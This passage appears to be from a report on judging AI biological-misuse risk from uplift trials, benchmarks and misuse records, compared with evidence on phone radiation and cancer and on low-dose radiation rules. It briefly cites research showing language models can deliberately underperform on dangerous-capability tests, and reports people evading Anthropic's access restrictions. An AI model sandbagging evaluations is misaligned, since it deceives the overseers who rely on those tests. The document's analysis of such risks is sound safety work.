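Active Site put about 77 people in each arm because it expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. From pilot simulations it predicted success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and a trial with about 75 people per arm would detect that difference nine times in ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the actual success rates, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is nearly a doubling of the success rate.

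Even the largest laboratory trial to date therefore can't establish whether mid-2025 models double a novice's chances, the factor that Anterola and colleagues suggest for a biological floor. The interval is also compatible with AI meaningfully reducing those chances.

The trial does rule out very large effects. Its figures suggest that the true success rate in the AI arm was probably between 2 and 13 per cent. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict this rate, and the median forecast was 27 per cent. The virologists among them predicted 40 per cent, and people with a strong forecasting record predicted 16 per cent. Active Site itself writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right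 for the models and the kind of user tested.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result should change their estimates of risk. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again afterwards, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. They therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk from their initial estimate. A developer calculating expected harm can't simply treat a trial's uplift as the change in attackers' chances.

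### Why novices did better on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a desk, taking up to 13 hours on the longest. It reports that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high.

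The estimate comes from two groups. Ten people without scientific training answered most of the questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one coding task each. Although the first group gave many answers, it had only ten people, and another ten might be better or worse at using AI.

The effect was nevertheless large and appeared on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts averaged 22 per cent. The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper containing the key information, and they suspect that AI therefore had little to add. This result is less certain than the others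 because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to answer.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two trials. The odds ratio for completing the laboratory sequence is about 0.8, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3, which barely overlaps with the interval from Zhang and colleagues. The desk workers did not have better models either, since both trials used OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

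The difference between the tasks explains more of the gap between the two trials' results. At a desk, a novice can hand in the model's answer, and would often score higher by doing so. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using models scored only 25. In the laboratory, a novice with a correct answer also has to recognise that it is correct, carry it out by hand and work out what went wrong when it fails. A model can therefore greatly improve novices' answers while barely changing how many of them finish the laboratory work. The desk trial is good evidence that AI gives novices access to specialist knowledge, but the laboratory trial, though small, is better evidence about their ability to produce anything.

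### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Many readers took the laboratory result as a sign that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. If so, better models might not help novices much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation against the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND.

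The DNA assembly task begins with a choice of pieces and method, which participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so poor lab technique looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. According to the participants' notebooks, just 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

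Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had likewise noticed that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

Wrong advice was thus one cause of the null result, though the reanalysis can't show how much it contributed. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or able than the rest. If so, the others would have done worse than 41 per cent even with perfect advice. The counts also come only from the AI arm. People in the internet arm had to make the same choice without a model, and the uplift depends on how often people in each arm chose wrongly.

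If better advice had led all 60 to use a workable approach and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, which is a generous assumption, 25 people would have completed the assembly task instead of 12. A third of the original 12 completed the whole core sequence. If a third of the 25 had also done so, the total would have been about eight of the 77, or 11 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet arm. A trial would need about 700 people per arm to detect that difference reliably with a two-sided test. Better advice on the other tasks might have raised the 11 per cent further.

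SecureBio's scientists also dispute how hard the manual skills are. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that a beginner can learn basic techniques within weeks, but that the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They point to the thousands of school and university students who learn laboratory work, but most of those students have teachers. The trial supports their view better, because more than half of the internet arm learned to grow cells with neither a teacher nor AI. Far fewer people managed the later tasks, so the argument holds for some skills but not yet for the whole sequence.

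### What this means for present models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters because novices write many of them. The reanalysis is good evidence that repeating the trial with newer models would remove one of the obstacles. It does not measure uplift, because no novice in the trial received the newer models' advice and nobody knows how many would have followed it correctly.

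Present models still have weaknesses that would matter in a laboratory. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the biotechnology company Gamow Labs gave five models the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 per cent of the grading criteria, which the company based on what the laboratories had decided. The models interpreted past experiments well. They often seemed to have the knowledge they needed, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. However, these were professional research decisions, and someone following a published method would face fewer of them.

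No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected 7 per cent of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. They have reason to be unsure of those numbers because they had badly overestimated the 2025 result.

### Trials with experts

Trials of 2026 models with trained biologists have tested only work done on paper, continuing an older line of research on planning. In RAND's 2024 study, 36 people with varied expertise planned biological attacks, and access to AI did not significantly change how workable their plans were. Compared with people who had only the internet, those with one of the two models did slightly worse and those with the other did slightly better. The models often refused to help, so the study partly measured their safeguards. In the same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4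 with 50 experts and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was significant.

Anthropic continued with small trials. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the company was the only one of seven developers with such a trial in July 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

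Anthropic later moved to experts and a harder task. It asked biologists with PhDs, but no weapons experience, to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours. Graders marked the protocols and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview gives these results:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
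|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures per protocol notable. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, though the control group had just six people.

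The comparison between models is less reliable. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using its predecessor, but this may reflect chance or a change in conditions, since they had three days to use their 16 hours and the earlier group had four. The overall scores are also hard to compare. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.82 times in one comparison and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, against a signal of 2 times. With Mythos Preview, biologists averaged 64 per cent of the marks and the control group 37 per cent, an uplift of only 1.7 times. The stronger model appears to give less uplift, probably because a different control group happened to score differently.

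We can't say that a result of 1.97 falls below 2 without an interval. Suppose that scores within each group typically varied by 30 per cent around the average. With ten people using the model and eleven in the control group, as in the Opus 4.5 trial, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5. If 1.97 counted as a pass and 2.03 as a warning, one participant's bad day could change the outcome. Like the ten runs on the cyber range, the trial needs a rule that accounts for its uncertainty.

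### How these tests mislead

A written protocol is a substitute endpoint, and Anthropic acknowledges that a large gap remains between even a perfect protocol and producing a virus. Substitutes can overstate risk, because a reader may be unable to carry out a model's excellent plan, or understate it, because someone with a flawed plan may correct it in the lab. Even the laboratory trial used substitutes, since its participants worked on separate, harmless tasks with materials supplied.

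Benchmarks can also saturate, as Cybench did, when models score too high for the results to show how dangerous they are. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark Anthropic had set for both. Anthropic had already dropped the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 saturated. Opus 4.5 also scored 0.604 on an AI research test meant to rule out danger below 0.6, and Anthropic then surveyed 18 of its own staff. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher. They may have been right, but a survey of the developer's employees is a weak substitute for a test that outsiders could repeat.

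*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks are saturated and no longer informative, but that a harder set still separates stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains have come mainly on these harder tasks, which the RAND researchers think are more relevant to real risks. A benchmark can therefore still show that a model has improved in a worrying area, even when its developer can no longer use it as a rule-out test.

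Researchers can also underestimate a model through weak elicitation, when they or their participants fail to get the best out of it. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result. An attacker with months to practise, or with software that someone else has built around the model, might do better than a student with four hours of training. However, Active Site's participants had advantages that an attacker might lack, including unfiltered models and a stocked laboratory. The trial could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much the models would help an attacker in practice.

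Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while scoring normally on others, though the researchers had prompted or trained them to do so. Human trials are probably less vulnerable to this problem than benchmarks. A multiple-choice exam about pathogens is easy to recognise as a test, whereas eight weeks of muddled questions from novices look much more like ordinary use.

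Their greater weakness is age. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November. One of the trial's senior authors notes in a piece for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. Setting it up took four people more than a year. Anthropic's paper trials are fast enough to finish before a release, but they use groups of only six to twelve people. Even these trials' results date quickly. In its safety document for Mythos 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the new model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

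A METR author proposes running a large trial about every six months, independent of any company's release schedule, to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model to the next trial would cost relatively little. Developers would still release models between trials and would tighten their safeguards if a later result was bad. This can work for a model on a company's own servers, but a company that has published the weights can't take them back after a bad result.

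## Weighing experimental against observational evidence

Uplift trials show what volunteers can do with a model on a set task. They can't show how many people are trying to cause harm or whether any have succeeded, so a developer also has to look at records of real use and real attacks. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, as they have for regulators of radio waves since 2018. That year, American government scientists reported tumours in rats exposed to mobile-phone radiation, but large studies of phone users have found little or no increase in cancer.

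### What each kind can show

Experiments avoid most confounding, the distortion that arises when exposed and unexposed people differ in other ways. But researchers often have to use stand-ins, such as rats for people, students for terrorists, or a harmless virus for a lethal one. They must then argue that even a sound result applies to the real case. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, Steph Guerra of RAND explains that nobody can test biology "end to end", because that would mean testing someone actually building a bioweapon.

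Observational studies use records of actual cancers or attacks rather than proxies for them, but their exposure data are often poor. People misremember how much they used their phones, and an AI company can't see what its users do with a rival's model. Harm can also be slow to appear, since tumours can take decades to develop and plots can take years. Unlike cancer patients, attackers try to avoid detection, so the records can miss them.

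### How formal schemes rank them

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the exposure came first, whether harm rises with dose, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, support from experiments, and analogy. He gave no scores and treated none as essential, whereas later schemes have firmer rules.

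| Scheme | Experiments | Observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford Hill's considerations | One consideration of nine, though potentially a very strong one | Supplies most of the others | A judgement about cause |
| GRADE, from clinical medicine | Randomised trials start at high certainty | Usually starts at low | High, moderate, low or very low certainty |
| OHAT, a version of GRADE for environmental health | Controlled animal experiments also start at high | Usually starts at low or moderate | A certainty rating for each body of evidence, then a hazard rating |
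| IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency | Animal tests alone can make an agent a "possible" carcinogen | Strong human evidence alone is enough for the top class | Group 1 (carcinogenic), 2A (probably), 2B (possibly) or 3 (not classifiable) |

Under GRADE, raters lower the starting level if studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is large or grows with dose. IARC classifies agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer at some dose, not by how much cancer they cause.

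Active Site's laboratory trial of novices would start at high certainty under GRADE. Raters would probably lower it to low certainty, taking off one level for the wide interval around its main result and another because students stood in for attackers. Reports of misuse, which have no comparison group, would rank lower still as evidence of how much AI helps. But one well-documented report can establish that somebody has tried to misuse AI, which no trial can do.

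### Limits based on heating

Regulators measure exposure to radio waves by the specific absorption rate, the power absorbed per kilogram of body, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). The international guidelines start from 4 W/kg over the whole body, the level around which heating is expected to begin to harm health. The limit is a tenth of that for workers (0.4 W/kg) and a fiftieth for the public (0.08 W/kg).

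The two factors provide a margin against overheating. Whether they also protect against cancer depends on whether radio waves can cause it without much heating, and at what dose. Scientists have no established mechanism for this, since radio waves carry too little energy to break up molecules as X-rays do.

### Tumours in male rats

The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) spent $30 million and about ten years studying whether cell phone radiation causes tumours in rodents. It exposed rats' whole bodies to radiation at 1.5 to 6 W/kg for two years. The NTP's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* reports "clear evidence" of a link with malignant schwannomas (tumours of the cells that sheathe nerves) in the hearts of male rats, and "some evidence" of a link with gliomas (a type of brain tumour) and adrenal gland tumours. The results for female rats and for mice were unclear.

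Heart tumours appeared in about 2 per cent of male rats at the lower exposure and 5 to 6 per cent at the higher. Each group had 90 rats, so the higher figure means five or six animals. The control group had none, although *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* gives a rate of 1.3 per cent for earlier control groups, which would predict about one. Six tumours against none would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time on a simple two-sided test. If one control rat had developed a tumour, that figure would have been about 12 per cent.

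The exposed males also lived longer, for reasons the NTP can't fully explain. Only 28 per cent of the control males survived to the end of the study, compared with half or more in most of the exposed groups. Older rats get more tumours, so longer life could account for part of the excess, but probably not all of it. Doubling the number of old rats should roughly double a tumour rate of 1 per cent, and the observed rate was several times higher than that. The NTP also found precancerous changes in the heart tissue, which are harder to attribute to chance alone.

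Even the dose is open to dispute. The NTP describes its higher exposure as four times the maximum for people, presumably comparing 6 W/kg with the American limit of 1.6 W/kg for the tissue next to a phone. The same exposure was 75 times the whole-body limit of 0.08 W/kg. The whole-body comparison is closer to what the rats experienced, but nobody knows which measure of dose would matter for cancer.

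A second study, by Italy's Ramazzini Institute, makes it harder to dismiss the first. According to *Risks to Health and Well-Being From Radio-Frequency Radiation Emitted by Cell Phones*, the study used exposures 60 to 6,000 times lower than the NTP's and still found more heart schwannomas in males at its highest dose. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), which writes the international guidelines, examined both studies in *Critical Evaluation of Two Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Field Animal Carcinogenicity Studies* (2020) and accepted neither as a reason to change the limits.

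### Studies of people who use phones

Interphone, a study in 13 countries published in 2010, asked people with and without brain tumours about their past phone use. The odds of glioma were about a fifth lower among regular users than among other people. Few scientists think phones protect the brain, and a likelier explanation is that phone users without tumours were more willing to take part than non-users without tumours, so the study overestimated phone use among healthy people. Among the tenth of users with the most call time, at least 1,640 hours, the odds of glioma were 40 per cent higher than among people who were not regular users. But some of these heavy users reported implausibly long hours, and patients looking for a cause may overestimate their past use.

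Thirty scientists weighed this result at an IARC meeting in 2011. *International and National Expert Group Evaluations* reports that they noted the increase among the heaviest users, called the animal evidence limited and the evidence for a mechanism weak, and classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B).

Cohort studies, which follow people forward in time, do not rely on patients' memories. A Danish cohort study matched more than 350,000 mobile phone subscribers to the national cancer register and found no overall increase in brain tumours. However, it counted people who had only a company phone as non-subscribers, so some heavy users ended up in the comparison group, which would tend to hide an effect.

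*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) combined 63 articles for the World Health Organization. The risk of glioma among mobile-phone users was 1.01 times that of other people (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 1.13). Risk did not rise with years of use or total call time. The review found moderate-certainty evidence that phones probably don't cause brain tumours, but only low-certainty evidence about people exposed at work and no eligible studies of adults exposed to masts.

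The review also checked national cancer registers, which don't depend on anyone's memory. If ten or more years of phone use had raised the risk of glioma by over half, the registers should show a rise in cases as phones spread. Three simulation studies found that the register data ruled out an increase that large, but not a small one. In a population where about 60 people per million develop glioma each year, a 13 per cent increase, the top of the review's interval, would add about eight cases per million users. That would be a low risk for any one person but, with billions of users, a large number of cancers.

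Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues replied in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al* that serious flaws undermine the review's conclusions. A broader critique, *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), argues that the series of 12 reviews provides "no assurance of safety". That is right if assurance means ruling out any increase in harm, but cancer registers are still evidence against a large increase in brain tumours.

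### High certainty about rats

Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in their review of animal studies for the same series, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*. They examined 52 studies and expressed high certainty that exposure increases gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats.

The "high" rating for rats means high confidence that the tumours are a real effect, while the "moderate" rating for people means moderate confidence that phones don't cause certain tumours. These conclusions could both be correct, so the higher rating doesn't mean the rat evidence should prevail. Mevissen and colleagues themselves write that applying the rat results to people is particularly complex without a known mechanism.

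The two reviews also cover different tumours. The heart schwannomas in the animal review have no direct counterpart among the main tumours in the human review, and the NTP acknowledges that scientists don't know whether heavy phone use is linked to heart tumours. The nearest human comparison is acoustic neuroma, a schwannoma on the nerve between the ear and the brain, for which Karipidis and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.03. The reviews conflict more directly on glioma.

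If the animal results applied to people, the existing margins would look much smaller. Mevissen and colleagues calculated benchmark doses, at which a fitted curve predicts the tumour in an extra 1 per cent of animals. The two positive studies of heart tumours gave doses of 1.92 and 0.177 W/kg. The public limit is a fiftieth of the heating level, but a twenty-fourth of the first dose and nearly half of the second. Microwave News' *RF animal studies* (2026) lists a March 2026 paper arguing that the limits fail to account for cancer risk seen in animals.

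Critics mainly object to how the animal review combined its studies. It relied heavily on the NTP and gave no pooled estimate, because its reviewers judged the experiments too different. Belenki and colleagues at Germany's radiation protection office pooled the studies they considered similar enough. *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), by Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, reports their results. With exposure, the odds of heart schwannoma were 9.11 times as high (interval 1.51 to 54.84), and the odds of glioma were 3.3 times as high (interval 0.46 to 23.84). Belenki and colleagues lowered the certainty from high to low because the intervals were so wide.

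According to ARPANSA, Mevissen and colleagues admitted many smaller errors but replied that different strains of rat shouldn't be pooled. They also argued that for rare cancers a positive study should count even when another is negative. They have a point, since a small study will often miss a rare cancer. That justifies giving a negative study less weight, but ignoring it altogether makes a false alarm impossible to correct. Low certainty isn't evidence of safety either, and the pooled result for heart tumours still points to harm.

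Researchers on both sides have a stake in earlier work. Ken Karipidis, who led the human review, works at ARPANSA, which has criticised the animal review. His critics include Ronald Melnick, who helped design the NTP study, and Lennart Hardell, whose studies had linked phones to brain tumours.

### Repeating the rat study

Teams in Japan and Korea published partial repeats in January 2026. Each exposed male rats of the same strain to 4 W/kg for two years, and neither found a significant increase in tumours. *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues, 2026) reports one heart schwannoma in each of three groups in Japan: 68 exposed rats, 70 that lived in the same equipment with the power off, and 70 in ordinary cages.

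In Microwave News' *NTP Lite* (2026), Joel Moskowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, objects that the study was too small to refute the NTP's findings. On a simple one-sided test, a study with 70 rats per group has only about a one in six chance of detecting a rise from 1.3 to 5.5 per cent. Pooling the two countries' data would raise that chance to about one in two. The researchers had planned to pool the data, but Microwave News found no update on that plan in either paper.

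Moskowitz's objection is only partly right, because a study can fail a significance test and still be informative. If the true rate in exposed rats were 5.5 per cent, one tumour or none among 68 would occur only about one time in ten. A single tumour is about four times as likely at a rate of 1.3 per cent as at 5.5 per cent. The exposed Japanese rats also lived longer than those in the unpowered equipment, so they should have developed more tumours. The result makes an effect as large as the NTP's less likely at 4 W/kg but does not exclude a smaller one.

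The study by Imaida and colleagues provides less evidence about 6 W/kg than about the lower dose it tested. They chose the lower dose because 6 W/kg had warmed the NTP's rats enough that it might have affected their tumours. Microwave News had heard that the Japanese team originally planned a 6 W/kg group too, but the paper doesn't mention this. In July 2026 three members of ICBE-EMF, a group of scientists critical of the present limits, argued that the design "systematically biased the project toward null results". A 6 W/kg group would have shown whether these laboratories could reproduce the original finding at the original dose.

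ARPANSA acknowledges in *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) that even 70 animals per group may be too few to detect rare cancers. It still treats the repeat studies as further evidence that radio waves don't cause cancer in animals, and it ranks human studies above animal studies. That ranking is reasonable for brain tumours, because the human studies are large and the registers support them. It is less reassuring for heart tumours, which the main human studies were not designed to find.

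IARC's advisers have recommended that it re-examine radio waves by 2029. Under its current rules, "sufficient" evidence in animals and "limited" evidence in humans would normally put them in Group 2A. If IARC instead judged the human evidence "inadequate", they would stay in 2B. A regulator could not use either label to estimate how many cancers to expect at 0.08 W/kg.

### A court asks for reasons

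The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set its limits on radiofrequency exposure in 1996, opened an inquiry into them in 2013 and decided in 2019 to keep them unchanged. In August 2021 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC*, that the agency had not properly explained that decision. The court found that the FCC had failed to respond to evidence of harms other than cancer, and had not dealt adequately with children, long-term exposure or changes in technology since 1996.

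The court accepted the FCC's explanation on cancer, didn't declare the limits unsafe, and left them in force while sending the matter back to the agency. A regulator can therefore lawfully keep a limit when evidence conflicts, but it has to explain why it finds the contrary evidence unpersuasive. AI developers have no such duty to outsiders unless a law or their own framework creates one. They would still benefit from explaining their reasoning, since leaving a threshold unchanged after a worrying result is also a decision.

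### Biological misuse in company records

Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with AI's help. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does provide evidence of use. It describes five cases in which scientists in places where the company doesn't offer its service worked with Claude on dangerous pathogens or toxins.

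In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a funding application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 wrote a complete funding application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The other two cases involved redesigning toxins, and the filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had built the filters to stop novices from making known weapons.

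Anthropic presents the cases as evidence of interest from states of concern, not of imminent attacks, and doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. All five projects could also serve medicine or defence. The company chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions gives some idea of that. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

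The cases are weak evidence of uplift. A virologist with a laboratory can write a funding application without Claude, and nobody knows how much time the model saved or whether it changed the science. But the cases do show that people with training and equipment want this help and will evade restrictions to get it, which matters more for a threshold about experts than for one about novices.

Outsiders can't check the account, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents. The National (2026) quoted a critic on X who complained about claims that "cannot be verified". Anthropic had good reason to protect people it doesn't accuse of anything, but it also has a commercial interest in how the public sees its models. An independent body could inspect the records in confidence and publish only whether they support the company's description.

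### Harm on record in cyberspace

There is much more observational evidence on cyberattacks, because they are common and victims can often see what they have lost. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The analysis included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so they may not represent all attackers.

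The September report describes actual damage. Suspected Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The cases are therefore direct evidence on the disputed part of the curve, because they show attackers doing real harm with models below the highest level of capability. How much AI added to that harm is still uncertain. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before AI agents could do the work, and Anthropic's view that such campaigns until recently needed many skilled people is an expert judgement without a control group. Breach reports and insurance claims could provide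 a partial check. Both should rise faster than before if AI has greatly increased the number of successful attacks, though better defences could hide some of the increase.

### "No attacks, so no risk"

The lack of biological attacks would be reassuring if AI made them frequent and enough time had passed. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is either 0.3 per cent, because AI makes no difference, or 3 per cent, because AI has raised it tenfold. Developers have been unable to rule out serious biological help from their models for only about a year and a half. Over a period of t years, the absence of an attack multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

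e^−(0.03 − 0.003)t

which is about 0.96 when t is 1.5. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely at the start should now give the higher one 49 per cent. It would take about 26 years without an attack to halve the odds. For online fraud, with thousands of incidents a month, the absence of an increase would be informative much sooner.

A better argument for calm is based on people who already have the skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in the piece that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them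 out, giving more people the skills may add less risk than the number of users suggests.

But people with PhDs aren't a random sample of the people AI might help. They have spent years under supervision and have careers to lose. Someone who wants to kill many people and lacks the training may be quite different, so the record of trained biologists is weak evidence of what that person would do with the skills. Terrorists are at least willing to use AI. The Irish Times reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using several AI tools, including for designing explosives.

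The absence of observed attacks is also weaker evidence of safety because attacks can take years to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, worked on chemical and biological weapons for years before it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the count, and would probably have killed many more if the cult had sprayed the liquid as planned. Someone who began a comparable effort with help from a 2025 model might not have finished yet.

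Safeguards also affect the record of attacks. The bird flu researcher got only limited help because Anthropic's filters kept the stronger models out of reach. It would be a mistake to argue from the absence of attacks under such filters that models don't need them. Models whose weights are public are a better test, because users can remove their safeguards. The lack of known attacks with those models is modest evidence that they haven't made attacks easy, although the strongest of them have been available for even less time.

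Physical obstacles give a more direct reason to doubt that an attack is close. In War on the Rocks, a bioengineer argues that any route to releasing an AI-designed virus still requires hands-on work by a trained technician. That claim is easier to check than the absence of attacks, but developers should expect it to weaken as laboratories become more automated.

### Questions to ask when the evidence conflicts

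A developer or regulator can work through conflicting evidence in this order:

1. Do the studies concern the same harm, the same people and the same dose? A trial of novices and a report about virologists may both be right, and may belong to different thresholds.

2. How small an effect could each study have detected? A null result counts against effects above that size and leaves smaller ones open. The calculation should come before anyone looks at the result.

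3. In which direction would each study's known faults push its result? Filters make misuse look less effective than it would be without them, while a company's choice of its most notable cases makes misuse look more serious than usual.

4. Has an independent group repeated the finding at the same dose? For AI this means testing the same model, with the same access and level of help, before the developer withdraws it.

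5. What else should be visible if the more alarming result is true? Cancer registers limited the plausible effect of phones. For biological misuse, the equivalent might be attempted purchases of dangerous genetic material, which should become more frequent well before a successful attack.

6. What range of effects is still compatible with all of this? Human evidence should narrow the range only for effects it could have detected. Where it could not have detected a dangerous effect, the experiments should set the upper end, with an allowance for how poorly their stand-ins represent the real case.

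## Choosing what to assume below the lowest measured effect

Below some level of dose or capability, the evidence doesn't show how much harm to expect. A regulator still has to assume some amount, because leaving the question open usually means treating the harm as zero. Radiation regulators have argued over this choice for decades. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to keep assuming the linear no-threshold model (LNT) but drop the best-known rule based on it.

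### Where measurement stops

Most radiation doses to people are a few millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert (Sv). The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year, mainly from natural sources and medical scans. American limits on extra exposure from nuclear plants and other licensed sources are 50 mSv a year for a worker and 1 mSv a year for a member of the public.

If harm is proportional to radiation dose, a tenth of the dose causes a tenth of the extra cancers. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of people in a study, so researchers need a hundred times as many people to detect the smaller effect. By a common estimate, a study needs about 500 exposed people to detect the effect of 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), 50,000 at 100 mSv, 5 million at 10 mSv, and 500 million at 1 mSv, the yearly limit for public exposure.

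Even a study of 5 million people could get the answer wrong if the groups it compares differ in other cancer risks. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so researchers are looking for "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background", as David Brenner of Columbia University puts it in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Under LNT, 10 mSv would raise a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 0.05 percentage points. If smoking raised that chance by ten percentage points, an exposed group with half a percentage point more smokers than the comparison group would show the same increase even if radiation had no effect.

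### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

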